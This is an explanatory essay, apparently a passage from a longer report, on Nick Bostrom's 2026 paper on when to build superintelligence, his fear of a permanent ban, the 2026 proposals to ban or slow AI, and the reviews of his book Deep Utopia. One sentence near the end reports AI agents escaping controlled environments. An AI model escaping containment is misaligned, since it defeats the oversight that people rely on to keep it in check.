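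Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter (*Import AI 445*) under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". His summary also explained that the best delay depends on how dangerous AI is at first and how quickly safety research reduces the danger, and that Bostrom would rather slow down near the end than pause now. Clark wrote that critics might compare this to catching a falling knife, since a pause that comes too early or too late does harm.

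Clark did not tell his readers that Bostrom was leaving out future generations, and he gave the paper's title without its subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. To a reader who doesn't know about that restriction, Bostrom seems to have weighed everything and decided in favour of speed. But Clark did not present the paper as a reversal. He introduced Bostrom simply as an academic who had taught many people about superintelligence and AI risk.

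Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* consists of the paper's abstract and a one-line introduction. Readers learn that Bostrom took "a person-affecting stance", but not what Cowen thinks. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper a case for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent".

In May 2026, WIRED returned to Bostrom with Levy's *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*. Levy called him a "doomer godfather" and his paper "quite a leap from his previous dark musings". He also wrote that Bostrom "leads Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute", which had closed two years earlier. Al-Sibai had mentioned the closure in 2025, and Wright had listed Bostrom with the Macrostrategy Research Initiative in July 2024.

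Levy's summary of the paper bears on whether Bostrom changed his mind, though his mistake about the institute does not. He wrote that, according to the paper, "a small chance" of AI killing everyone might be worth taking. Bostrom already wanted superintelligence built eventually in 2014, and nobody can want that without accepting some small chance of disaster, so this claim would have been no leap. The paper goes much further. In its simplest model, building superintelligence raises the life expectancy of people now alive as long as the risk of extinction is below about 97%, as the Brazilian article *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (Exame, 2026) reported.

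Levy asked Bostrom what had changed for him, and Bostrom did not name anything. He called himself "a fretful optimist", excited by what AI could do and aware that it could go wrong. Futurism pointed out that he had used the phrase before. But he said he had been "irked" by people who argue that anyone who builds AI is going to kill them and their children. He may therefore have written the paper partly because he thought a popular argument was bad, which he could think without becoming more confident that AI is safe.

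Much of the press coverage that year made Bostrom sound either far more hopeful or far more alarmed than he was. Exame described him as the godfather of the doomers, now going in the opposite direction, but also explained that he did not recommend launching superintelligence immediately and was considering only people alive today. The Swiss site Watson titled its interview *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d'années* ("Humans could benefit from AI for thousands of years"). In the interview, Bostrom makes this conditional on everything going to plan, and says that alignment is far from solved and the risk remains considerable.

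In September the Argentine site Infobae presented Bostrom as a thinker who wants to slow AI development. Its article *Nick Bostrom, filósofo sueco* (2026) centers on his remark that progress is the last thing anyone needs when heading in the wrong direction, and its writer treats his warning as something like an evacuation order. Bostrom made the remark in a 2011 magazine interview. It fairly reflects the mood of *Superintelligence*, but it isn't evidence of what he thought fifteen years later.

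Some critics objected to the reasoning behind both of Bostrom's warnings. Émile Torres is a prominent opponent of longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions made now. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which is hostile to Torres, traces this opposition to longtermists' fondness for wild thought experiments and to Bostrom's arguments about very small reductions in existential risk. *Astronomical Waste* makes an argument of this kind. It counts so many possible future lives that extinction and a permanent ban both look like almost unlimited losses. Someone who rejects that count has much less reason to accept either warning as Bostrom first stated it.

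The 2026 paper does not depend on any such count, because it leaves out future people. Levy objected that if AI killed everyone, nobody else would ever be born, a "big difference" from everyone alive today dying in the ordinary way. Bostrom replied that he had "obviously been very concerned with that", but that in this paper he was asking what would be best for people who already exist.

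## Could the world end up never building superintelligence, and would that be a catastrophe?

Bostrom thinks the world will probably build superintelligence one day, but he worries about the small chance that it never does, because he thinks the loss would be enormous. A critic could doubt that a ban on advanced AI would last, or that a world without superintelligence would be so bad. Both objections depend largely on how such a ban could start and what would keep it going.

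### How fear could turn into a permanent ban

Bostrom described a route with four steps in his 2023 interview with Read, going by the transcript in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*:

1. People pay more attention to the dangers of AI.
2. Attention becomes stigma, until nobody can say anything good about AI.
3. Governments ban advanced AI, and nobody dares to argue against the ban.
4. The ban becomes an orthodoxy, which AI tools for surveillance, propaganda and censorship protect from challenge.

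Bostrom did not explain how stigma would turn into law, and it often doesn't. Tobacco companies lost the argument about smoking decades ago, but cigarettes are still legal almost everywhere. Human reproductive cloning supports his case better, since many countries have outlawed it and few scientists defend it. But advanced AI could bring a great deal of money and military power, which cloning people does not.

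The fourth step is the hardest to believe. The governments with the best surveillance tools would also have a lot to gain from better AI, and they could quietly exempt themselves from the ban. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists this problem among the ways a pause could go wrong. A pause might exempt national security and so push AI work into the military, or states might sign an international agreement and then cheat. In either case, somebody would still be developing advanced AI, perhaps in the worst possible way, so the ban would not be a permafrost. A permafrost would require every capable government to keep to the ban sincerely, or one authority strong enough to make them.

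In a quieter scenario from the same list, governments might introduce a brief moratorium to let safety research catch up. It might then become what Bostrom calls a "permaban", or governments might keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent. Neither path requires anyone to decide against superintelligence forever or to censor anything. Bostrom still thinks stigma matters, because a moratorium that arises from a popular movement against AI is harder to lift than one that officials arrange for practical reasons.

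### Putting it off, one generation at a time

In a footnote to that list, Bostrom explains why people might keep extending a pause even if they all want superintelligence eventually. People often care far more about what happens today than about what happens next year, but hardly distinguish between ten years from now and eleven. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting. Bostrom's example is someone who has decided to go swimming but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50% a minute to explain that reluctance.

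This could delay a launch forever, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that launching superintelligence has an expected harm of 10 on launch day, because everyone might die, and a benefit of 30 five years later. Suppose also that people divide the importance of anything D years away by 1 + D. Ten years before the launch, the harm counts for 10/11, or about 0.9, and the benefit for 30/16, or about 1.9, so they approve the plan. On launch day, the harm counts for the full 10 and the benefit for only 30/6, or 5, so they postpone the launch by ten years, and the plan looks good again. This could not happen with a constant discount rate, because the harm and the benefit would keep the same relative weight as the day approached.

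Bostrom adds that a similar delay could arise among people who discount consistently. At any given time, the people with influence over the launch might be neither very old nor very sick, so waiting a few decades would be in their own interest. By then, new people would have replaced them and would have their own reasons to wait.

This second mechanism is weaker than it looks. If people care only about their own survival, waiting another year is worth it roughly when it reduces the danger from AI by more than their chance of dying that year. Suppose the leaders have a 0.3% chance of dying each year, AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety research removes a twentieth of the remaining danger every year. At first, waiting a year reduces the danger by 2.5 percentage points, which is easily worth it. But after about forty years the danger has fallen to around 6%, and another year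 would remove only 0.3 points. A new group of leaders making the same calculation would then decide to launch.

Selfish but consistent leaders could delay superintelligence for decades, but they wouldn't delay it forever unless something else changed. A breakthrough against ageing might be such a change, since waiting would do very little harm if hardly anyone died. Bostrom points out that even then, people could have reason to launch eventually if life afterwards would be much better. An endless delay is more plausible if people are inconsistent, as in the swimming example, or if the leaders would lose their power after a launch.

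Bostrom says competition would probably prevent indefinite procrastination, because a developer that keeps waiting will lose to one that doesn't. He is more concerned about a world with a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. Anyone designing a pause therefore faces an awkward trade-off, because the control that stops developers from racing also removes the competition that would end the pause.

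### Why he would rather have AI first

Bostrom also worries about a ban because AI is one of several dangerous technologies on the way. He told Read that humanity might first have to survive very advanced synthetic biology, then molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), and then still face the danger from AI. If AI came first and went well, it would deal with the other two, so humanity would have to get through one danger instead of three.

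Suppose biotechnology has a 5% chance of destroying humanity, nanotechnology 5% and AI 10%. If AI comes last, humanity survives all three with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, so the total risk is about 18.8%. If AI comes first and success removes the other two dangers, the total risk is 10%.

These numbers are invented, and the comparison assumes that AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. But if developers hurry to build AI before the other technologies, they will have less time to make it safe. In this example, it is better to let AI come last once haste raises the risk from AI above 18.8%, an increase of about 9 percentage points. If AI would be 40% dangerous now and only 10% dangerous after a long wait, waiting is much safer, even though humanity has to survive two other technologies first.

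The limit is even lower if a successful superintelligence would remove only part of the other risks. If it halved them, for example, developing AI first would carry a total risk of about 14.4% without haste, and haste would stop being worthwhile once the risk from AI itself passed about 14.6%.

Bostrom had already made this argument in 2003 and again in *Superintelligence*, where he added that superintelligence would almost eliminate natural risks such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and pandemics. So the argument can't be evidence that he had become less afraid of AI. In 2023 he used it for the first time to explain why too much fear would be dangerous.

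This reasoning had not led Bostrom to recommend speeding up AI in 2014, because he judged the dangers of waiting to be low, as *Superintelligence 27* notes. Governments could also get AI before advanced biotechnology by slowing down biotechnology instead of speeding up AI. Bostrom has long recommended choosing between technologies in this way, which he calls differential technological development, and he told Read that the useful question is which ones to accelerate and which to hold back. He also told her that his comparison was too simple, because people need some time to prepare for AI.

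Mowshowitz agreed in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* that, other things being equal, it would be better for AI to come before the other dangerous technologies, but he doubted that the other dangers were close. He expected decades to pass before he worried more about nanotechnology or synthetic biology than about nuclear war, unless AI brought them nearer. He also thought AI at its 2023 level was making those dangers worse, and that this would probably continue until someone built AGI.

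AI and biotechnology may not arrive in a neat order, which is a serious problem for the argument for heading straight to superintelligence. Even the direct route passes through a period in which weaker AI systems help people design pathogens. Bostrom accepted much of this in 2026, when he wrote that specialised AI systems could spread the ability to make new and more lethal bioweapons shortly before AGI arrives. He took this as a reason to keep that period short, but it could equally be a reason to delay entering it until biological defences are better.

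Two commenters on Mowshowitz's post raised other objections to the argument. The first thought that humanity should go through almost any other technological revolution before AI, because those would resemble changes it has already survived and would be good practice. The second pointed out that AI is rarely the only remedy. Settlements away from Earth would protect humanity against a pandemic or runaway nanotechnology without adding an existential risk, so only the protection AI adds beyond such alternatives should count in its favour.

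The second commenter's point is valid but limited, because self-sufficient settlements may take longer to build than a dangerous pathogen. The commenter also conceded that settlements would not help against an intelligent enemy or a disaster large enough to affect the whole solar system. To survive such a disaster, people would have to settle around other stars, and nobody could reliably enforce a ban on AI across such distances. If humanity ever spreads that far, a permanent ban will probably fail somewhere.

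### Would a world without superintelligence be a catastrophe?

Never building superintelligence would be a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but Mowshowitz and others thought it would be far less tragic than everyone dying. People under a ban could still have friends, children and work they care about. They would miss out on benefits that no human has ever had, and many people won't accept that this is comparable to extinction, however large those benefits are.

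Bostrom's better argument, which he made to Read, is that a ban might end in extinction anyway, because civilisation is unlikely to survive another thousand years. Even a constant yearly risk of about 0.07%, or one in 1,400, would make the chance of surviving that long less than half. But the risk might fall over time, because a civilisation that survived the invention of dangerous technologies might get better at controlling them.

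The loss also looks different to someone who cares only about people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom's 2026 paper, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most such deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. For people alive today, a century-long ban would be about as bad as a permanent one, since nearly all of them would die before it ended. On this view, it matters much less whether a ban could really be permanent.

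A ban on superintelligence need not stop ordinary medical research during that century, or the use of AI systems that are good only at biology. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could come from weaker AI or from research without AI, especially if AGI is several decades away. It could then make sense to wait much longer for superintelligence. A ban would do more harm if it also covered the narrow systems that could have found the treatment.

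Probably the most common objection to Bostrom's warning is that a world that is too cautious has a thousand years to correct its mistake, but a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct that one. The commenter on Mowshowitz's post who wanted other technological revolutions to come before AI made this objection, and added that society had changed so much in the last hundred years that it seemed unlikely to get stuck without AGI forever.

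Bostrom replies that AI tools could stop public opinion from changing, in a way that no earlier government could, and that civilisation may not have a thousand years. Someone concerned with people alive today could add that a correction in the year 2200 would come too late for them. These replies show that excess caution can't always be corrected, but they don't show that it is as hard to correct as extinction. Even a very oppressive regime could split, lose a war or change its policy. So if the two mistakes were equally likely, it would make sense to be more afraid of building superintelligence too early than of being too cautious.

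### Which mistake is more likely?

Bensinger, however, thought the world was far more likely to do too little about AI than too much. He saw trying to get the public and politicians around the world to respond sensibly to a fast-moving technical field as almost a desperate last resort, with results nobody could predict. The same unpredictability worried Bostrom when he compared public concern to a wrecking ball. They drew different conclusions because Bensinger thought doing nothing was much more dangerous.

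Mowshowitz put the chance of never building AGI between 1% and 10%, assuming that it is not too hard to build and that civilisation doesn't destroy itself for at least a few decades. He thought it would be incredibly hard to get everyone to pause, and just as hard to keep the pause going indefinitely, because the ability to train powerful systems would spread and the temptation to do so would grow. He wrote that nobody in 2023 knew how to stop AI even crudely, let alone how to stop only the dangerous kinds.

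He was also sceptical of lock-in, the idea that a society could get stuck in one state for a very long time. Philosophers who study the long-term future, such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill, often argue that this could happen, but he doubted that early choices have such lasting effects. His doubt is reasonable for history up to now, though less convincing for a future in which a government can read and interpret everyone's messages, because no past society has lived with that.

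His range is compatible with what Bostrom said, since Bostrom only ever called a permanent ban unlikely. Even generous assumptions about each step lead to a low figure. If rising attention had a one in three chance of producing a lasting stigma, the stigma a one in three chance of producing a worldwide ban, and the ban a one in three chance of becoming permanent, the chance of all three would be about 4%.

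A 4% chance of losing most of the future would be worth worrying about, but whether people should stop raising the alarm about AI depends on what more alarm would do. If a permanent ban and an AI catastrophe were equally bad, a campaign would be worth running if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe by more than it raised the chance of a permanent ban. Bostrom has never estimated either effect. Someone like Mowshowitz, who thinks the catastrophe is both more likely and worse, would accept a considerable increase in the risk of a ban for a small gain in safety.

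Mowshowitz also thought that the best level of concern depends on how well people respond to it. Moderate concern is enough if governments are good at picking out the dangerous systems. If they can only restrict AI broadly, they may need much more concern before they act at all, and they will do more damage when they do. He warned that many regulations target the wrong systems, taking away useful everyday AI while leaving the most advanced development alone. A world with plenty of stigma and red tape could therefore still build superintelligence too early.

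### What has happened since 2023

Bostrom warned Read in November 2023 that three more years of equally fast change in attitudes would pretty much bring a permanent ban. Those three years have passed, and none of the leading AI powers has banned advanced AI, but politicians and campaigners are openly pushing for a ban.

Many of the proposed limits on AI would not be permanent. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares came close to proposing a permanent ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom points out that their proposed treaty has no end date, but that they still seem to want superintelligence built after a very long delay. They suggest first using genetic engineering to produce a team of exceptionally intelligent people who could guide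 the world through the transition. They are therefore not aiming for a permanent ban, but a treaty with no end date could easily stay in force longer than they intend.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement on superintelligence. It calls instead for a prohibition on development until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Under the second condition, a lack of public support would keep the prohibition in place even after scientists agreed that the danger was under control. If AI had become as stigmatised as Bostrom fears, that support might never come, and the prohibition would last forever without anyone having intended it to.

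The institute also published a poll in which 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This is strong evidence of public concern but only weak evidence for a permafrost, since the figure combines people who want proof of safety with people who would reject superintelligence even if it were proven safe.

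Calls to ban superintelligence grew louder in 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September there were bills to do so in both the United States and Britain. Later that month, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act before another warning shot. World leaders at the United Nations asked for milder measures, mainly pacing and coordination. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but said the situation called for practical solutions.

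The proposal closest to what Bostrom fears is the American bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need the government's approval to deploy their most advanced systems. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also says that American policy should be to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence anywhere in the world.

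The ban is broader than its name suggests because it covers systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI, as well as systems that exceed them. It also covers systems that someone could easily modify to match those abilities. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

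Still, a law labeled permanent is not permanent in Bostrom's sense, because Congress could repeal it and nothing in the sponsors' summary would stop people from arguing for repeal. The bill would create a department to monitor advanced AI, and that department would have strong reasons to keep its powers, but the bill would not create the censorship that Bostrom thought could make an orthodoxy permanent. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

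Superintelligence is also far from carrying a stigma that nobody dares to challenge, even among some of the bill's supporters. Two of them work for companies that are trying to build it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill while saying that superintelligence could go extremely right as well as extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path but supported a ban only "for the foreseeable future".

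By the end of the year the leading companies were asking for limits too. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal speed limit on AI that helps build its own successors. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that Anthropic would also delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on later ones. On the same day OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each new level of capability.

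None of this amounts to a ban. Anthropic's delay is a matter of weeks, and OpenAI's proposal lets development continue whenever the safeguards are good enough. Critics in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) complained that Amodei's legislation would still allow dangerous progress. Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026) reported that Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December and again demanded a pause and a ban. He said that voters all over the country had responded well to candidates who opposed the advance of AI, though he was describing support for his own cause.

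A more surprising change came in November from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he warned that superintelligence was arriving and asked the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable and that the only question is how to build it safely. Few people in his position would have said that in 2023. But he also said that AI could become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field, which suggests that people can still praise AI in public.

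Governments have regulated the industry much less strictly than the campaigners would like. The European Union has postponed the duties in its AI Act for high-risk systems, such as those that help choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. These duties have little to do with superintelligence, but the delay suggests that European lawmakers worry about burdening AI companies as well as about the products they make. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that created a voluntary process for developers to share new models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes. The White House accord that he and leading AI companies signed in September is also voluntary.

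Investment has also continued. The day before Sanders's speech, Jeff Bezos unveiled a new AI chip and Ergo, an Amazon model with 1.1 trillion parameters that anyone can download and modify. Phillips also reports that the industry immediately criticized Amodei's call for a speed limit. A worldwide ban would have to overcome resistance from companies that are still spending heavily and from the governments that want them to succeed.

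The first of Bostrom's four steps has clearly happened. The second has happened only in some circles, the third has got as far as a few bills, and there is little sign of the fourth. In the United States, party politics may make a lasting orthodoxy less likely. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, while Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight, and it is hard to make an opinion unquestionable when one side attacks it. But Bostrom warned in 2026 that polarisation could destroy institutions' ability to pass careful safety rules, leaving a choice between very little regulation and a blunt ban.

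The rise in concern since 2023 also may not be the kind Bostrom feared. He pictured people copying each other's criticism of AI until it became a stampede. But ExecutiveGov reports that when ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September 2026 to speed up AI oversight bills, they cited incidents in which AI agents had escaped from controlled environments. If AI has turned out to be harder to control than people thought, more concern is warranted, and people can be much more worried than they were in 2023 without being too worried.

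## What does Deep Utopia ask, and is it a case for optimism?

Four months after telling Read that fear of AI might go too far, Bostrom published *Deep Utopia* (2024), a long book about what life could be like if AI went well. He assumes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth and technology it brings. He then asks what they would live for once nobody needed human effort for any practical purpose.

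Bostrom told Greenberg that in making that assumption he had set aside three hard problems: alignment, governance (which includes stopping people from using well-behaved AI for war or oppression) and the ethical treatment of digital minds. He thought somebody should at some point ask "What then?", but he wanted people to spend most of their time making sure they get that far.

### A week of lectures

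*Deep Utopia* is an odd mixture of philosophy and fiction. An older version of Bostrom lectures for a week, with a chapter for each day, and students interrupt him with questions. According to Matthew Hammerton's (2024) review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the frame story follows three friends who gatecrash the lectures and then unwind at the public baths. At the last lecture, the crowd spills out of the door, and a dean stops the lecture before the fictional Bostrom can reveal the meaning of life.

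Bostrom also gives his students stories to read. One, told in letters, is about Feodor, a fox who wants to improve the world and joins a pig in a failed scheme to abolish suffering in the forest. In another, the world's richest man leaves his fortune to a space heater because he thinks it did more for him than the people around him did. The trustees can't work out how to benefit an object with no preferences, so they add an AI system to it, and the heater gradually becomes superintelligent. At the end, a character asks what the trustees should have done if the heater had asked to remain a heater. People in a solved world might face the same question about themselves, since they could become something very different from what they are now.

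Reviewers disagreed about how well this works. Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten review, saw only the vaguest connection between the fox and the philosophy, but he admired the prose and thought the stories made a dense book easier to read. Hammerton called the format "a worthwhile but not wholly successful experiment". A popular science blogger, in a three-star review also titled *Deep Utopia* (2024), found the book bewildering and felt it held something deep that a reader could never quite extract.

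Bostrom told Greenberg that he wrote the book to give readers an experience that would help them think about the questions for themselves, not to defend a thesis. The book is therefore hard to use as evidence of what he believes, because he tries out many ideas without committing to them and has his characters raise some of the objections.

### From plenty to a world where nobody needs to do anything

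Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockaigne, where walls were made of sausage and cheese rained from the sky. In *AI and the meaning of life*, Cuthbertson, who interviewed Bostrom for The Independent, points out that full fridges and food delivery apps have more or less made it real. Bostrom's argument starts from this kind of abundance and moves step by step to much stranger conditions.

Abundance alone does not end work. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would become four to eight times richer and would hardly need to work. Bostrom told Greenberg that people now work perhaps 25% less, and have mostly chosen to consume more instead. Some of what they buy is valuable to them only because other people have less of it. Two billionaires cannot both own the biggest yacht in the world, for example, so no amount of growth could satisfy everyone.

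Bostrom expects paid work to end for a different reason. People might still want more money, but they couldn't earn it if AI systems did almost every job better and more cheaply. He thinks full unemployment would follow, with a few exceptions.

He considers this a fairly superficial problem, as long as people have enough to live on. They would need a culture of leisure, with schools that teach children to enjoy art, nature, games and conversation instead of preparing them for jobs. Hammerton found this part of the book persuasive, partly because Bostrom discusses historical cases of people living roughly this way.

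Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy". He is much more interested in "deep redundancy", in which people lose their practical reasons for doing anything at all. Someone who loses only her job still has all the projects that can fill a good retirement. She can run to keep fit, for example, and she has a good reason to, because nobody else can do it for her. But Bostrom imagines tiny robots that condition the body during sleep, which would keep her just as fit if she spent the day on the sofa. She wouldn't need to study to learn things either, because an AI system could edit the knowledge directly into her brain.

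Bostrom calls this condition "post-instrumental". He compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together and gives them shape. People have always had to earn money, brush their teeth and look after each other, and it is hard to know what would give their lives shape if they no longer had to.

The runner's one remaining reason to go out may be that she enjoys it. But in Bostrom's final step, which he calls a "plastic" utopia, people also have full control over their bodies and minds. She could have the pleasure of a long run, or any other feeling, without getting up. She could also make herself incapable of boredom, so the usual worry that utopia would be dull is not the most serious one. Bostrom worries more that people would become "pleasure blobs", contented and completely passive.

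Each step depends on more speculative technology than the one before it. Replacing workers would only require AI that is cheap and competent, but rewriting someone's desires would require a very detailed understanding of the brain. Cuthbertson writes that the plastic stage could be years or millennia away, while Bostrom told Greenberg that it might come soon after advanced AI. Hammerton expected many readers to see deep redundancy as a low priority for now. They could reasonably take Bostrom's points about unemployment seriously and leave the rest for later.

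### What could still be worth having

Bostrom thinks the strongest reason to want a solved world may simply be that it would get rid of "all the bad stuff", including the suffering of animals as well as people. A review of *Deep Utopia* (2024) on the blog Bayesian Investor quotes a footnote in which he imagines an advanced civilisation that comes to Earth and insists on preserving the ecosystem in its natural splendour, predators included. But most of the book is about what good things would remain, and Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against the worry that life would be futile.

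Bostrom begins with pleasure, which he told Greenberg is intellectually uninteresting but might be the single most important thing. He thinks people dismiss it because they picture drug addicts on dirty mattresses, and that many would change their minds if they could sample the pleasures available in a solved world.

Bostrom thinks pleasure would be better still if it came with what he calls "experience texture", such as the beauty of a painting or the understanding of a deep truth. People could improve their own minds to appreciate far more than anyone can today. Alexander reports that Bostrom is unsure whether they would eventually run out of interesting things to appreciate. One of his answers is that some pleasures don't depend on novelty, so a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on their 200th birthday, may be as good as one they drank a century earlier.

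Besides experiences, Bostrom's utopia includes activities worth doing for their own sake, and "artificial purpose" to give those activities a goal. Golfers already have such a purpose. They want to get the ball into eighteen holes, and using a club is part of the goal, since otherwise they could pick up the ball and drop it in. People in a solved world could likewise set themselves goals that rule out help from AI. The availability of that help need not spoil the activity, just as climbers don't feel cheated when a helicopter could have taken them up the mountain.

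Some people will object that these purposes are fake, because nobody needs the ball to go into the hole. Bostrom answers that social ties can create real ones. Suppose Anna cares about Ben, and Ben wants her to do something herself. She can't give him what he wants by having a machine do it. Bostrom called this simple version "a bit hokey", but he thinks subtler cases are common. For example, a family that keeps up a tradition to honour its ancestors can't have robots perform the rituals.

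He also thinks people would notice reasons for acting that more urgent ones now hide. He calls these "quiet values" and compares them to the stars, which are there during the day but invisible. If there were no injustice to fight and no illness to cure, it might make sense to care much more about making one's life beautiful or honouring the dead.

### Where these answers are weakest

Alexander reads the rings as answers for people with increasingly strict ideas about what counts as cheating. Someone who only wants to avoid empty pleasure can contemplate great art, and someone who wants a challenge can take up sport. He finds the answers less convincing as the standards get stricter, and thinks the idea of friends creating purposes for each other is a little gimmicky.

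He also doubted that sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could tell a weightlifter exactly how much she could lift in two years, and a competition would have little point. If people had artificial bodies, the winner might be whoever could afford the best one. People still enjoy chess although computers beat all of them, but this only partly answers the objection, because nobody knows in advance which of two human players will win. Alexander's objection applies mainly to contests, though. A person could enjoy dancing or climbing even if she knew exactly how well she would do.

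Alexander thinks religion might not survive either, because superhumanly intelligent people could work out whether any religion is true. The rituals would lose their purpose if none is, and going to church might feel like a bureaucratic chore if one is. This is less of a problem for Bostrom than it seems, because people can honour their grandparents without any belief about God.

Bostrom himself raises a more serious problem for social ties. He writes that a superintelligent AI could build "a perfect parent substitute", so that parents would slightly harm their child whenever they did some "DIY parenting". AI companions might also become better friends than people. Greenberg replied that he would find a conversation much less meaningful if the other party were not conscious. Bostrom said that people might stop thinking about this once they were used to AI companions, and that some of these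 companions might be conscious anyway. He wanted to find out whether people's disgust at a life with AI companions has a good reason or is only a prejudice, and was not recommending such a life.

A plastic utopia adds a further difficulty, because Ben could remove his wish that Anna do something for him as easily as he could take a pill. Her purpose would then last only as long as he chose to keep the wish. Bostrom could reply that people already rely on each other's choices, and that few would want to remove their affection for their friends. But this dependence on choice would make social purposes more like golf than they first appear.

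### Meaning without being useful

Even a life full of pleasure, games and friends might seem pointless. Bostrom examines this worry using the work of the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who specialises in the meaning of life. According to Metz's theory, as Hammerton summarises it, a meaningful life must be directed towards what is good in a way that produces something of value. People whose efforts make no difference can't meet that condition.

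Bostrom asks why they would need to. A virtuous person could still love and appreciate the good things around her, and in a solved world she would have more of them and more time to appreciate them. He then offers his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", on which a person can have a meaningful life without actively producing anything good. Metz called *Deep Utopia* (2024) brilliant and important in an endorsement on Bostrom's page for the book.

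Hammerton thought the theory deserved consideration, but he noted that Bostrom does not systematically defend it against its rivals. Bostrom has therefore shown that life in a solved world could be highly meaningful on at least one plausible account, but not that this account is correct. He also does not explain how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a given loss of meaning, which we would need to know to judge whether the exchange would be worth it.

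Alexander made a simpler point in Bostrom's favour, that most people today are not transforming society either and are just getting by. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out being needed by others. A few people depend on an ordinary nurse or parent every day, and many would miss being needed like that more than any grand achievement.

Bostrom leaves the question open. He writes that people should look for the best trajectory instead of the best state, which suggests that they could move into a solved world gradually and decide along the way how much of their old lives to keep. Alexander's favourite idea in the book was a passing suggestion that people could set up zones without AI help, where a climber who fell into a crevasse would really die. He was disappointed that Bostrom did not develop it. Alexander's main complaint was that a book with so much fiction has no story about people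 living in utopia. He thought that if Bostrom could not tell such a story, this would be a reason to doubt that their lives would be satisfying.

### Whose utopia is it?

The economist Robin Hanson was less sympathetic in his Overcoming Bias review, *Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*. He thought Bostrom had asked how people much like Bostrom, meaning left-wing academics in rich Western countries, would want to live if they had everything. People from other societies, past or present, might care far more about honour, conquest or having a huge number of descendants, and Bostrom says little about these. Hanson expected future values to differ from today's at least as much as today's differ from those of a few centuries ago.

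Bostrom sees part of this problem. When he and Greenberg discussed AI companions, he said it is very hard to form an opinion about them that reflects more than one's own upbringing and personality. If so, the same is probably true of opinions about his five rings.

Ginevra Davis objected in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* that Bostrom keeps his utopia too human. She argued that people with full control over their bodies and minds would change themselves, and would probably share the world with minds that were never human. She found it strange that a transhumanist says so little about such minds. The story of the space heater is a partial exception, since it is about what people owe to an artificial mind they have created. But her objection is a good one, because the more people change, the less their lives need to resemble the ones Bostrom is trying to find a purpose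 for.

### Why he wrote it

With more people now working on the dangers of AI, Bostrom turned to what happens if AI development goes well. He found most thinking about this still shallow. He told Greenberg that most people can list several dystopias but would struggle to name one utopia, and that hardly anyone would want to live in the utopias people have attempted. He notes in the book that most utopian writing is about handling familiar problems better, for example by distributing scarce goods more fairly, and that very little is about a world without such problems.

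Bostrom thought this gap could have practical consequences. If AI goes well, somebody, perhaps an AI company, a government or humanity as a whole, will have to decide what kind of future to aim for. He said the book has "a secret purpose", which is to give those people something to read beforehand. He hoped it would put them in a generous and open-minded mood, because he worried they might otherwise go with the first idea that came to mind.

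Cave (2026) has since taken up the same question in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute. Cave argues that society must not only avert disaster but also decide which changes it wants from AGI. Bostrom also had a purely philosophical reason for writing *Deep Utopia*. He compared the book to a particle accelerator, because extreme conditions can help people see what their values consist of.

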